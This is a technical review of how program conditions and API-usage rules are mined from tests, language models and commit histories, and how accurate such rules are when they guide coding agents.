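If only one in three of the conditions a tool reports is correct, an obvious remedy is to have someone review the list. Early evidence for this was encouraging. Ernst and colleagues asked two programmers to add a "+" operator to the pattern language of an uncommented 563-line C program. The program finds text that matches a pattern and replaces it. The programmers also had Daikon's output from 100 of the program's 5,542 tests.

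They expected a certain loop to run on every call of its function, but one of the reported conditions allowed for calls in which it did not. When they searched the recorded runs for such calls, they found some that used positions of 101 and above in an array with 100 elements, a bug that nobody had noticed despite the 5,542 tests. Daikon also reported that the program called two functions equally often. They attributed this to the test data, concluding that the 100 tests had never taken one of the branches. After they changed the program, most conditions elsewhere in it were the same as before, which was some evidence that they had not broken anything.

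These two programmers already understood the task, were reading the code closely and could query the raw data. In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) tested the skill more directly by asking 30 people to sort Daikon's conditions for three Java programs into correct and incorrect. Depending on the program, participants rejected an average of 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct conditions and accepted an average of 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones.

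Errors of that size can leave the agent with more wrong rules than right ones, even after review. Suppose Daikon reports 100 conditions, 28 of them correct, as in the banking system. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 20% of the correct conditions and wrongly accepts 40% of the others would keep about 22 correct conditions and 29 incorrect ones, which raises precision from 28% to 44%.

### How language models write conditions, and how researchers score them

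A language model does not need test runs to propose a condition. It can read a function called `withdraw`, or a sentence that describes it, and write that the balance must fall by the amount withdrawn. It usually writes the condition as executable code, so that a computer can check it. In Python, a postcondition for a function that returns the largest element of a list could be:

`assert result in a and all(result >= x for x in a)`

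A postcondition for a function that returns the largest element of a list can require that the result is in the list and that no element is larger. A correct function would also satisfy the first condition alone, but so would a function that returned the smallest element. Researchers therefore score whether a postcondition is *correct*, meaning that a correct program always satisfies it, and whether it is *complete*, meaning that incorrect programs violate it. These scores correspond roughly to precision and recall.

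Researchers usually measure completeness by planting faults in the program, such as changing "less than" to "greater than". They call each faulty version a *mutant*. A mutant of `withdraw` might add the amount instead of subtracting it. The condition "the new balance is not negative" is correct but would miss this mutant, while "new balance = old balance − amount" would catch it.

Some researchers measure a condition's correctness by running the program's tests with the condition switched on, and others use a verifier, which searches for any input that breaks the condition. Tests are the weaker standard. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) wrote 603 tests by hand for the postconditions in 40 tasks, covering every branch of the programs. They then generated another 1,662 tests automatically, which exposed wrong conditions that the hand-written tests missed.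 None of the 24 models in the study got all 40 tasks right, though most of those models are now well behind the best.

### What the benchmarks found

*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) uses 420 methods from 121 real Python and Java projects, whereas many benchmarks of this kind use short, self-contained exercises. The methods average about 30 lines, with more than 20 mutants each. A model's set of postconditions counts as correct if it holds throughout the project's tests, and as complete only if it is correct and catches every mutant. The table gives results for a single attempt and for at least one success in five attempts.

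| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Correct, best of five | Complete, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 20.7% | 82.2% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 80.2% | 44.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 39.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 22.9% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 20.4% | 6.4% |

These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher, but the gap between the two measures may remain. Two thirds of Claude's correct sets missed at least one planted fault, and extra attempts did not close the gap.

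Zhang and Zhai examined 50 incorrect sets from GPT-5 and Claude. In 54% of them, the model misused the language for writing postconditions, often by confusing values from before the call with values from after it. A short grammar guide in the prompt fixed many of these errors and raised Claude's correctness to 81.4%, though its completeness rose only to 28.3%. In another 34%, the model required something that neither the code nor the documentation supported. One function was documented as removing repeated and trailing underscores, but the model also forbade leading ones. For another, the model inferred from the comment "doesn't handle signed values" that the result could never be negative.

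Invented requirements like these worry a maintainer more than bad syntax does, because a condition with bad syntax fails as soon as somebody runs it, while an invented requirement may stay in a guardrail until a valid change violates it.

The researchers also examined 50 cases in which a correct set had missed a mutant. In 78% of them, the conditions constrained the returned value too loosely, for example by checking only its type or a rough range. In another 16%, they left part of an object's state unconstrained. Long methods were much harder than short ones. With only the code as input, Claude produced complete sets for 38.8% of methods under 20 lines, but for 7.6% of those with 40 lines or more. Methods that depended on other parts of the project were also harder than self-contained ones, which is a problem for agents because much of their work involves such code.

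The benchmark probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose methods with good documentation and tests that covered at least 90% of the lines. They also had to leave out most repositories at the start, because they could get only 941 of the 10,000 candidates to run automatically.

### Saying when a condition applies

A true postcondition can still raise false alarms if it does not state which inputs it covers. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) gives the example of a function that finds the largest prime factor of n. Its documentation requires n to be greater than 1 and not prime. A model wrote a postcondition that held on every test, but a verifier reported a violation for n = 1, which the documentation excludes.

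Richter and Wehrheim had models write specifications for 164 short Python problems, with and without preconditions. When GPT-5 wrote only postconditions, 86.6% of its answers passed the tests, but only 13.0% passed the verifier. Adding preconditions raised these figures to 89.0% and 81.1%. The improvement is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers counted a specification as unsound if it accepted any invalid input, and a postcondition alone accepts every input. To control for this, they supplied the correct preconditions to both groups. Models that had written both parts still did better, by about ten percentage points on average.

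The verifier, CrossHair, cannot always complete a proof, so the researchers accepted any specification for which it found no violation within 60 seconds. Their figures are therefore also somewhat optimistic. Even so, the figures suggest that a model asked only what a function should return will omit many conditions on valid inputs that it could have stated. The same omission would make an agent's rules wrong in some cases. For example, "The balance must fall after a withdrawal" is false when the request is refused, and an agent that followed it literally might change the code so that a refused withdrawal still reduces the balance.

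The preconditions also made the specifications better at finding bugs. In a set of student-level programs with 31 real mistakes, CrossHair found 14 using GPT-5's full specifications and 3 using its postconditions alone. With hand-written specifications it could confirm 19, so GPT-5's full specifications came fairly close to the verifier's limit.

### Letting the model try again

Language models do much better when they can test a condition and revise it. *SPECMIND* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lets a model propose a postcondition, run it against the tests and mutants, and continue or stop based on the results. On short Python problems, Llama 4 Scout's postconditions were correct 73.3% of the time in a single attempt and caught 36.0% of the mutants on average. With up to 12 turns, these rose to 99.4% and 89.6%. Sampling up to 12 independent answers reached only 84.9% and 52.6%, so most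 of the gain came from the feedback. The multi-turn process cost about a quarter of a cent per function.

Differences in counting make these completeness figures hard to compare with Zhang and Zhai's, which are far lower. Le and colleagues give partial credit for each mutant caught, whereas Zhang and Zhai give credit only when a set of conditions catches every mutant. The feedback also makes the score easier to raise, because it came from the same tests the model had to satisfy and the same mutants it had to reject. A condition can improve on those mutants without improving as much on other faults.

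Le and colleagues also tested the method on real mistakes, using 384 incorrect solutions that people had entered in programming contests, each paired with a correct one. With up to ten submissions, the method produced conditions that accepted the correct program and rejected the incorrect one in 39.6% of cases, compared with 27.9% for independent sampling. The main experiment used different programs, so its 89.6% is not directly comparable, but 39.6% is likely the better guide to unplanned bugs.

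A postcondition checks a function only when it ends, but an agent can break a step in the middle. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, therefore study assertions inside functions. One of their examples is a function that merges overlapping time intervals. The intervals must be sorted by start time, but the faulty version sorts them by end time. An assertion just after the sort shows where the mistake is, whereas a wrong final answer would leave the agent to search for it.

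These assertions are harder to write. Without training for this task, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.63 for correctness and 0.26 for completeness. Typical mistakes included checks that could never fail, such as one requiring a list to have a length of at least zero. Le-Anh and colleagues then trained models on assertions that had held in correct programs and had caught planted faults. This training improved correctness by up to 56% and completeness by up to 358%. Tests and planted faults could also filter an agent's candidate rules without any training, if the project's tests are good enough.

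### Copying the code's mistakes

Mining conditions from existing code can turn a bug into a requirement. Suppose `withdraw` fails to reject negative amounts, so a request to withdraw −50 adds 50 to the account. A miner might infer from this code that every request no larger than the balance should succeed.

Two earlier systems, AutoSpec and SpecGen, revise a specification until a verifier confirms that the current code satisfies it. Richter and Wehrheim object that if the code has a bug, the finished specification describes the bug accurately and can never expose it. This objection should be decisive for anyone who wants to prove the program correct. To avoid the problem, they hid the body of each function from the model and gave it only the function's name, inputs and documentation, along with some surrounding context.

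Preserving behaviour is a more modest aim. If an agent's task is to let `withdraw` accept a second currency, a useful check compares the new version with the old one and reports any unplanned difference. Conditions inferred from the old code can support this check even if that code was wrong. A condition that records a bug does no harm until somebody fixes the bug, when the check will report the correct change as a violation. A project should infer these conditions from the version before the agent's change, because otherwise the agent's mistakes may become rules.

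Ignoring the code has drawbacks too. On Zhang and Zhai's benchmark, GPT-5's sets were complete 29.0% of the time when it saw only the code and 17.7% when it saw only the documentation. Correctness differed less, at 49.3% and 43.4%. But the benchmark treats the existing implementation as correct, so a model can copy a bug without losing marks, which biases the comparison in favour of reading the code.

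A project could infer conditions both from test runs and with a language model, then look at where they disagree. Richter and Wehrheim found such a disagreement in a published set of example programs. According to its documentation, one function returned a square root whose square differed from the input by *less than* a given margin. For an input of 2 and a margin of 0.25, it returned 1.5, whose square, 2.25, differs from 2 by exactly 0.25. The documentation and the code could not both be right, and only a person could decide which to change. Such a conflict is better raised with the maintainers than turned into a rule for an agent.

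### Conditions as live guards

Projects rarely use mined conditions to block anything in normal operation. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold large sums of money, are an exception. The blockchain keeps a public record of every transaction, so a tool can infer conditions from real use instead of a few test values. *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents Trace2Inv, which does this for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Like Daikon, it starts from templates and fills in the details from recorded runs. The resulting conditions serve as guards, stopping any transaction that breaks them.

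The researchers tested the guards on contracts hit by 27 known attacks. The best single guard would have stopped 18 of them. Some combinations of guards had a false positive rate as low as 0.28%. The two figures come from different configurations.

Here "false positive rate" has its statistical meaning, the share of legitimate transactions that a guard wrongly blocks. At a rate of 0.28%, a guard on a contract with 10,000 legitimate transactions and one attack would block 28 legitimate transactions. Even if it also blocked the attack, only one of the 29 blocked transactions would be an attack, a precision below 4%. Blocking the other 28 may still be worthwhile when the attack could empty the contract.

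The guards work even though many of their conditions are artefacts of past transactions. No contract requires a transaction to resemble earlier ones, but the conditions are useful because an attack is likely to look unusual. Such conditions would be harder to justify for a coding agent, because a new feature often has to produce values that the program has never produced, whereas legitimate transactions mostly repeat earlier ones.

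## Rules about the order and use of function calls

Many rules link one function call to another. For example, a program that opens a file has to close it, and one that takes a lock has to release it. A condition on values describes only one function at one moment, so an agent can get every value right and still break such a rule by leaving out a call.

The simplest rule about call order is the *two-event rule*, which requires a program that calls *a* to eventually call *b* afterward. Le Goues and Weimer write it ⟨a, b⟩, with examples such as ⟨open, close⟩ and ⟨lock, unlock⟩. Some longer protocols can't be built out of pairs, but many miners report only pairs because a person can check one far more easily than a large state machine.

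### Mining pairs by counting

A miner can find candidate pairs of methods without running the program. Le Goues and Weimer's miner for Java lists up to 30 paths through each method. It follows each loop at most once, and assumes that any branch can go either way and that any called method can return normally or throw one of its declared exceptions. For each pair of methods *a* and *b*, it then counts *n*, the number of paths that call *a*, and *e*, the number of those that later call *b*. The pair's *support* is *e*, and its *confidence* is *e*/*n*.

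Confidence alone can't separate a pair that holds on 19 of 20 paths from one that holds on 950 of 1,000, since both come to 95%. Engler, Chen and colleagues, in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, wanted to find errors in operating-system code without knowing its rules in advance, and ranked candidates by a statistic that takes the amount of evidence into account:

z = (e/n − p0) ÷ √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here p0 is a baseline rate, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation in *n* observations. With p0 at 0.9, the two pairs score

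z = 0.05 ÷ √(0.09/20) ≈ 0.75

z = 0.05 ÷ √(0.09/1,000) ≈ 5.3

A pair that really held 90% of the time could easily reach 19 out of 20 by luck, but it would hardly ever reach 950 out of 1,000.

The formula gives low scores to rules that a project rarely uses. For a pair with no exceptions, z is √n ÷ 3, so a helper function that the code calls ten times, always correctly, scores about 1.05. It would need 250 correct calls to match the score of the pair with 50 exceptions.

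A worse problem, which more data can't fix, is that some common patterns aren't rules. Code that prints one line very often prints another, so "print, then print" has high support and confidence, and its z rises with the size of the program, even though printing only once isn't a bug.

Le Goues and Weimer report that, on a million lines of Java, Engler's method gave a positive score to 2,808 candidate rules, of which 13 were real, a precision of 0.5%. This figure is a little unfair to the method, which ranks candidates for a programmer to read from the top and works better when someone supplies a list of important functions. Nobody would do either for an agent's rule file.

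### Evidence from error handling

An earlier miner that Weimer helped develop also checked whether each path passed through error-handling code, which programmers test less and get wrong more often. The miner kept a pair only if *b* followed *a* on at least one error path and was missing on at least one other. Both methods also had to come from the same package, and every value used in *b* had to appear in *a*. On the same million lines, it reported 649 candidates, of which 69 were real rules. It found five times as many rules as Engler's method while reporting under a quarter as many candidates, but 89% of its candidates were wrong.

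Both miners report a rule only if at least one path breaks it. This makes sense for finding bugs, since a rule that nobody has broken leads to no bug. But it suits agents badly, because the output omits rules that every programmer on the project has always followed, and an agent may be the first contributor to break one.

### Weighting the evidence by code quality

Le Goues and Weimer argued that these miners were wrong so often because they treated all code as equally good evidence. Code that an experienced developer wrote years ago and nobody has needed to change since is probably a better guide to the rules than code pasted in last week. If the paths that break a candidate rule are in worse code than the paths that follow it, the violations are more likely to be mistakes, and the rule is more likely to be real.

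They measured seven properties of the code on each path:

- churn, meaning how recently and how often the version history shows each line changing
- the share of all the project's commits made by the last person to edit the line
- how much of the code is copied from elsewhere
- how readable it is, according to a model trained on people's judgments
- how often the program is likely to take the path
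- whether the path is possible at all
- how many paths the surrounding code has

Engler's method could not distinguish a real rule in Ptolemy II, that `doneReading` must be called after `getReadAccess`, from a false one, that `isEvaluated` must be called after `isConstant`. As an example, the table compares the paths that follow each candidate rule with those that break it.

| Measure | `doneReading` called | `doneReading` missing | `isEvaluated` called | `isEvaluated` missing |
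|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted frequency of the path | 39% | 4% | 31% | 58% |
| Highest readability (0 to 1) | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Average revision of last change, out of 29,324 | 15,387 | 20,884 | 25,189 | 19,238 |

Code that violates the real rule is newer, harder to read and rarely run, while code that doesn't follow the false rule is older, easier to read and run more often.

The miner computes more than 30 numbers for each pair from these measures and the older counts. A linear model, trained on candidates the researchers labelled by hand, converts the numbers into a score, and the miner reports every pair above a cutoff. Churn was the most useful measure, but it helped little in projects with a short recorded history, such as the database HSQLDB with 72 revisions, and much more in those with thousands. This miner uses the history only to estimate how trustworthy code is,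 whereas other miners take the rules from the commits themselves. Authorship was also useful, but the measure would need rethinking where agents make most of the commits, because the agent would count as the most experienced developer.

Le Goues and Weimer tried two cutoffs on twelve Java programs with over 1.5 million lines in total. The balanced cutoff gives equal weight to precision and recall, and the strict one maximises precision.

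| Miner | False-positive share, over rules | Violations of the valid rules |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier miner, using error handling | 89% | 663 |
| Balanced cutoff | 63% | 884 |
| Strict cutoff | 3% | 355 |

The strict setting produced only one incorrect rule, which was that code calling `beginTransaction` in Hibernate, a library for storing Java objects in databases, must later call `commit`. Such code may instead call `rollback`, which cancels the transaction, but very little of the code in the study did. An agent that obeyed this rule would save changes it should discard.

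A false-positive share of 3% would be good enough for an agent's instructions, but it does not measure precision over violations, because the researchers did not check whether the 355 violations were real errors. They also tested the model by shuffling all the labelled candidates and holding back a tenth at a time, so it had usually trained on other candidates from the same program. A project that turns to a miner because it has no list of rules would have no labels to train the model on, and the study does not show how well the model would work on such a project.

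The strict setting found only about a third as many valid rules as the earlier miner. The total number it missed is unknown because there is no complete list of true rules. Le Goues and Weimer instead measured recall against the rules that they or earlier researchers had already identified. This can only overstate a miner's recall, because the list includes every valid rule the miner found and omits only rules it missed. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the size of an unseen population from the overlap between samples, but that requires assumptions about how the rules are distributed that nobody can justify for source code.

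### False alarms when the rules run as checks

Legunsen and colleagues report the most discouraging figures for precision over violations: 83% of the reported violations of hand-written rules were false alarms, as were 98% of those of mined rules. Their detailed results help to explain these high rates.

Most of the rules found nothing. Only 11 of the 182 hand-written rules and 3 of the 17 mined ones led to even one bug. The rules that did find bugs varied enormously:

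| Hand-written rule | Violations inspected | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock a synchronized collection while looping through it | 22 | 19 | 14% |
| Flush a stream before reading the bytes written to it | 123 | 55 | 55% |
| Call `hasNext` before `next` | 157 | 4 | 97% |

The `hasNext` rule, the standard teaching example in research on this subject, did worst of all the rules that found anything. A very similar mined rule produced 98% false alarms.

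One way to reduce false alarms is to test the rules and keep the most precise ones. The four hand-written rules with the lowest shares of false alarms reported 31 violations, of which 26 (84%) were bugs. But these four rules found only 26 of the 110 bugs that all the hand-written rules found. Choosing rules by their test results also makes them look more precise than they would be on new code.

Choosing rules by their severity would have worked badly. The people who wrote the 182 rules graded each one as an error, a warning or a suggestion. For rules graded as errors, 91% of alarms were false, compared with 77% for warnings and 88% for suggestions. Legunsen and colleagues suggest that developers may already have noticed and fixed the most serious mistakes. If so, the error rules might do better on an agent's new code than on code that people have used for years, but they did not test this.

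The researchers repeated the experiment with hand-written rules on 18 larger and better-tested projects and inspected all 742 violations, of which 86% were false alarms. By publication, they had sent 75 of the suspected bugs to developers, who had accepted 13, rejected 16 and not yet decided on the rest. Developers responded much less favorably than in the first experiment, so even the 14% of violations counted as real may be too high.

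### Rules with more than one right answer

The `hasNext` rule produces so many false alarms partly because calling `hasNext` is not the only way to make a call to `next` safe. Calling `next` on an empty list throws an exception, and a programmer can prevent this by calling `hasNext` first or by checking that the list's size is above zero. Either check is enough, so a miner that has learned only the first will wrongly report all code that uses only the second. Hibernate's `commit` and `rollback` are alternatives in the same way.

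In *Alattin*, Thummalapenta and Xie mine patterns that can contain "or". Their small example uses six pieces of code that call `next`. Three call `hasNext` both before and after it, as a loop does, so a rule that requires both calls would flag the other three. A rule that accepts any check found in the six examples fits them all, but is permissive enough to miss real mistakes. The best compromise accepts either the two `hasNext` calls or a size check, and fits five of the six. Each added alternative removes some false alarms but may let some bugs through, and no setting avoids both false alarms and missed bugs.

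### Comparing detectors on known mistakes

Legunsen and colleagues could not measure recall, because nobody knew how many bugs the 200 projects contained. The MUBench benchmark avoids this problem by collecting known API misuses. Amann, Nguyen and colleagues extended it from 84 misuses to 191 in *Investigating Next Steps in Static API-Misuse Detection*, adding 107 that Legunsen's team had reported and developers had agreed to fix. Amann's team then used it to compare their own detector, MUDetect, with four older ones.

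MUDetect turns each method into a graph. The nodes are calls, values and checks, and the edges show the order of the calls, where each value goes, and which check controls which call. The graph also distinguishes `getBytes()` from `getBytes(String)`, which converts text using a named encoding. Two of the older detectors can't do this because they record only the method's name. MUDetect treats subgraphs that occur at least ten times in a project as patterns, and reports code that matches only part of one, unless the code fully matches an alternative pattern. It ranks the findings mainly by how often the pattern occurs compared with how often the same deviation does, since a deviation that keeps recurring is probably legitimate.

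Amann and colleagues measured precision on the top 20 findings in each of ten projects, and recall on 225 misuses, 191 from the benchmark and 34 more that the detectors found. They also tested how much each detector could find under ideal conditions by giving it plenty of examples of the correct usage.

| Detector | Precision over violations, top 20 | Recall | Recall with ideal examples |
|---|---|---|---|
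| GrouMiner | 2.6% | 3.1% | 51.2% |
| DMMC | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.3% |
| Tikanga | 8.2% | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| Jadet | 8.8% | 6.7% | 16.9% |
| MUDetect | 21.9% | 20.9% | 72.5% |
| MUDetect, learning from other projects | 33.0% | 42.2% | not tested |

MUDetect more than doubled the best earlier precision and nearly doubled the best earlier recall, but nearly four in five of its top findings were false alarms. Of these, 74% were unusual but correct code. In nine cases, the code called `hasNext` again after `next` to check whether anything was left, and MUDetect flagged it because no further `next` followed.

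The table's precision figures also cover only the top 20 findings, whereas recall counts a misuse at any position in the list. When the researchers tuned the ranking on the original benchmark, the best formula put 19 of the 34 misuses that MUDetect had found in the top 20, and the average position of all 34 was about 92. Someone who read only the top 20 would therefore see considerably fewer misuses than the recall figure suggests.

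The gap between 20.9% and 72.5% shows that the detector mostly lacked examples. The project contained an average of 228 uses of the library features whose misuse it caught, against 39 for those it missed. Learning from other projects on GitHub doubled recall, but it can't help with a project's private functions, which no other project uses. Outside examples could also mislead the detector. The cross-project version missed 17 misuses that ordinary MUDetect had found, and ten of these involved functions defined in the project under test, which may use its own functions differently than other projects do.

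A lower threshold would let a miner learn from fewer examples. DMMC found six misuses that no other detector found, and in three of them its input contained exactly two uses of the function, one correct and one incorrect. DMMC could not determine from those two uses which was the mistake, and relying on so little evidence probably contributes to its low precision of 7.5%.

### Generating tests to refute a rule

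All these methods decide from existing code whether a regularity is a rule. Kang and Lo (2020), in *Adversarial Specification Mining*, instead try to break each candidate rule, as Gabel and Su did. Gabel and Su altered the calls in a real program, whereas Kang and Lo's tool, DICE, writes small tests for a Java class from scratch. DICE therefore checks whether the class permits a sequence of calls, not whether a particular program needs to avoid it.

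DICE first runs a set of tests and records every two-event property that holds in all of them. The properties follow six templates, such as "*b* always comes later than *a*", "*b* never comes later than *a*" and "*b* always comes before *a*". One successful example is enough to make a property a candidate, so most candidates are false. DICE then searches for counterexamples with EvoSuite, a program that evolves tests by randomly changing them and keeping the most promising.

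DICE steers its search by scoring how close each test has come to breaking a property. For example, a candidate property for a data structure with the methods `push`, `pushAll` and `isEmpty` might be "`isEmpty` returns false only after a successful `push`".

| What the test does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Neither event occurs | 1.0 |
| One event occurs, but the test neither supports nor breaks the candidate | 0.66 |
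| It calls `push`, and then `isEmpty` returns false | 0.33 |
| It calls `pushAll`, and then `isEmpty` returns false | 0.0 |

A test that obeys the rule scores better than an unrelated test because it is only one change away from a counterexample. For example, replacing `push` with `pushAll` still puts something in the structure, which refutes the candidate. If 100 rounds of evolution produce no counterexample, DICE stops searching for one and moves on to other properties.

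For three classes, human experts had already labelled all 1,998 possible properties as true or false, and 133 were true. Kang and Lo gave DICE the whole list. With 15 minutes of computing per class, it refuted 1,740 of the 1,865 false properties (93%), leaving 125. EvoSuite without their changes left 557. If DICE wrongly refuted none of the true properties, 133 true and 125 false ones would remain, raising the share that are true from 7% to 52%.

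DICE could also lose true rules. A generated test can open a file and never close it, which looks like a counterexample to ⟨open, close⟩. To avoid learning from such incorrect usage, Kang and Lo made DICE ignore any call that throws an exception, along with everything after it, and discard tests that leave files or network connections open before it builds its final model of a class. But neither precaution would detect a lock that a test never released, so the method is weakest on rules whose violation does damage without throwing an exception.

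Other rules don't fit the templates. For example, one of the classes splits up text, and after its `hasNextToken` method returns false, code must not call `nextToken` until it has called `reset`. DICE correctly refutes the rule without the `reset` exception, but its templates can't express the rule with the exception, which involves three events, so the output includes neither. Kang and Lo considered longer templates and noted that the number of candidates would grow exponentially.

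### Reporting only violations that fail

Pradel and Gross (2012), in *Leveraging test generation and specification mining for automated bug detection*, also generate tests, but use them to filter warnings rather than rules. Their tool generates and runs many tests, mines rules from the ones that pass, and checks only the failing tests against those rules. If a failing test breaks a rule, the tool reports the violation along with the test. In ten well-tested Java programs it produced 54 warnings, and the researchers judged all of them correct.

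The perfect score seems to come mostly from the filter. Legunsen and colleagues took their 17 mined rules from the same line of research but checked them during tests that mostly passed, and 98% of the violations they inspected were false alarms. The comparison is rough because the programs and tests were different, but it suggests that a mediocre rule can help explain a failure even when it is useless for predicting one. The score also depends on the judgment of the researchers themselves, who, according to Legunsen and colleagues, did not report the 54 bugs to the programs' developers.

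Pradel and Gross give no figure for recall in their summary of the work, but by design the tool misses any violation that no generated test reaches, and any that a test reaches without failing. A generated test has no expected answer, so it usually fails only if the program crashes or throws an exception. It would pass if a method returned a wrong number or left a file half written. The tool would be a good automatic check on a coding agent's new code, because it would seldom interrupt correct work and would give the agent a failing example to fix. However, a lack of warnings would not be evidence that the agent had followed the rules.

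## Rules learned from commit history

A *snapshot* of a project, its code at one moment, doesn't show how the code got there. Suppose a file calls `addListener`, which signs an object up for notifications, and then `removeListener`, which cancels them. The file looks the same whether a programmer wrote both calls at once or added the second a month later to fix a memory leak. The later fix is much better evidence that leaving out `removeListener` is a mistake. Commits preserve this evidence because each one records the code before and after a change, with a date, an author and usually a message. Several miners therefore take their rules directly from commits.

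### Files and functions that change together

Some rules are only about changes, such as "whoever edits this file must also edit that one", so no single snapshot of the code can contain them. *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes* (Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues, 2005) describes ROSE, a tool that finds such rules by counting how often programmers have changed particular files, functions and variables in the same commit. ROSE ignores commits that touch more than 30 items, since many of them merge a branch of unrelated work.

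Support and confidence work here as they do for pairs of calls, except that the miner counts commits instead of paths. Suppose a project has a schema file, which defines the tables in its database, and a migration file, which holds the commands that bring existing databases into line with the schema. The schema file changed in 40 commits, and the migration file changed in 34 of those. The rule "if the schema changes, change the migration file" then has

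support = 34

confidence = 34 ÷ 40 = 85%

Confidence depends on the direction of the rule. If the migration file changed in 68 commits altogether, the reverse rule has the same support but a confidence of only 50%.

The 85% figure is not enough to determine why the other six commits did not change the migration file. There are at least five possible reasons, and each calls for a different instruction to an agent.

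| Why six commits changed only the schema | What the history would show | What follows for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The programmers forgot the migration | Later commits add it as a fix | The rule is stronger than 85% suggests |
| They committed the migration separately | The author's next commit contains it | The rule applies to a whole task, not to each commit |
| The edit needed no migration | Only comments or layout changed | The rule needs a condition |
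| The project did not use migrations yet | The six commits are the oldest | The rule now has no exceptions |
| The project has stopped using that file | The six commits are the newest | The rule is obsolete |

A miner that only counts can't distinguish these cases. ROSE normally gives old and new commits equal weight, and Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether favouring recent ones would help. In Eclipse, a programming environment that its developers often restructured, recall rose from 24% to 28% on the queries where ranking mattered. Recall hardly changed in the GCC compiler. This is a little surprising because ROSE's predictions for GCC had worsened after release 3.0, which the researchers blamed on outdated commits.

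Tracking changes to parts of a file can reveal rules that are missed when counting changes to whole files. In one part of Eclipse, a source file changed in 40 commits, and a settings file changed in only 20 of them. But when programmers changed one array in the source file, they also changed the settings file 10 times out of 11. ROSE also found links that no analysis of the program's code could reveal, such as four pages of PostgreSQL's documentation that share examples and have to change together.

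To measure accuracy, the researchers replayed the histories of eight open-source projects, using only earlier commits to predict each later one. Given a single changed item, ROSE made suggestions 66% of the time. On average, 29% of its suggestions were right, and they covered 33% of the other items in the commit. That coverage was 44% for commits that only altered existing code and 25% for those that added or deleted something. This is a drawback for agents, which often have to add features.

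ROSE can also warn a programmer who seems to have forgotten something. The researchers required a support of at least 3 and a confidence of at least 90% for these warnings, so the schema rule would never have produced one. When they removed one item from a finished commit, ROSE issued a warning in only 3% of cases, and about two thirds of the items it suggested were right. When they left the commit complete, it issued a warning in 2% of cases. They conclude that its warnings "should be taken seriously".

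That conclusion depends on how often changes are incomplete. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes and forgets something in 100 of them. At these rates, ROSE would give 3 warnings about the incomplete changes and 18 about the complete ones, so at most one warning in seven would be useful. The real figure could be somewhat better, because some commits that the researchers treated as complete may have been missing something. ROSE looks more useful as a guide to what an agent should read before it edits. When ROSE made suggestions from a single changed item, its top three included a correct one 70% of the time.

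### Calls that programmers add together

*DynaMine* (Livshits and Zimmermann, 2005) looks for method calls that programmers add in the same revision of a file. This is more specific than finding files that change together, which tells an agent where to look but not what to write. The tool compares each revision with the previous one, lists the new calls, and counts how often calls appear together in these lists. It skips the first version of every file, where many calls are added at once and are often unrelated. It also ignores any method that programmers have added more than 100 times, such as `equals`, because very common calls appear alongside many unrelated ones.

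Livshits and Zimmermann cite earlier research in which fewer than 2.5% of one-line changes added functionality, and most of the rest seemed to be corrections. DynaMine therefore ranks a pair of method calls higher if a programmer once added either call in a one-line change. If someone adds `addListener` in one revision and only `removeListener` in the next, an ordinary count records a broken pair, but DynaMine treats the second revision as a probable bug fix. The 24 pairs the researchers chose from this ranking had 222 violations in the code, compared with 32 for 28 pairs from a ranking by confidence.

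Livshits and Zimmermann tried DynaMine on Eclipse and the text editor jEdit, which together have over 3.6 million lines of code. They picked 56 patterns from the output, mostly by glancing at the method names, and then ran both programs for several minutes to see whether the patterns held. In these runs, 32 of the patterns occurred, and they count 21 of those (66%) as confirmed. They report 263 violations in all.

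Their standard for confirmation was generous. A pattern could qualify if the program followed it more than five times and broke it at most twice as often as it followed it. One confirmed pattern in jEdit pairs `contentInserted` with `contentRemoved`. The first method runs when text appears in the editor and the second when text disappears, and the researchers themselves write that there is no reason for the two to match. The violation count is also too high, because 60 of the 254 violations involving pairs of calls belong to pairs that the runs had marked as unlikely to be rules.

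DynaMine skips the first version of each file, so it misses any pattern whose calls are always added when a file is created. This could become a bigger problem as agents write more of a project's code, because an agent can easily write a complete file in one commit.

### Calls that replace other calls

When a commit removes one call and puts another in its place, it shows which of the two the programmer preferred at that date. Hora, Anquetil and colleagues, in *Mining System Specific Rules from Change Patterns* (2013), turn repeated replacements into rules:

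1. They compare the old and new versions of every method that a revision changed, and record which calls the programmer deleted and added. To reduce noise, they use only small modifications, with one call deleted and one added.
2. They treat the two calls as a replacement if the method changed, if the class it belongs to changed, or if both did.
3. They keep a replacement as a rule once it has occurred in at least two revisions. This filters out many changes that the compiler would have forced programmers to make everywhere at once.
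4. They move forward through the history and test each rule only on revisions later than the ones it came from.

Without the last step, a rule could score well simply by matching the commits that had suggested it.

One of their rules comes from Ant, a tool for building Java programs. In August 2004 Ant's developers added a helper, `FileUtils.close`, to replace several lines of code they repeated wherever Ant closed a file. They were still switching to it in February 2010, and some of the code they had to fix was newer than the helper. The old way of closing a file still compiled and worked, so nothing alerted a programmer who used it.

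Hora and colleagues compared their mined rules with the general-purpose rules of two linters, PMD for Java and SmallLint for Smalltalk. The table gives precision, measured over violations.

| Project | Mined rules | Warnings from mined rules | Precision, mined rules | Precision, generic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 31 | 1,460 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Tomcat | 20 | 577 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
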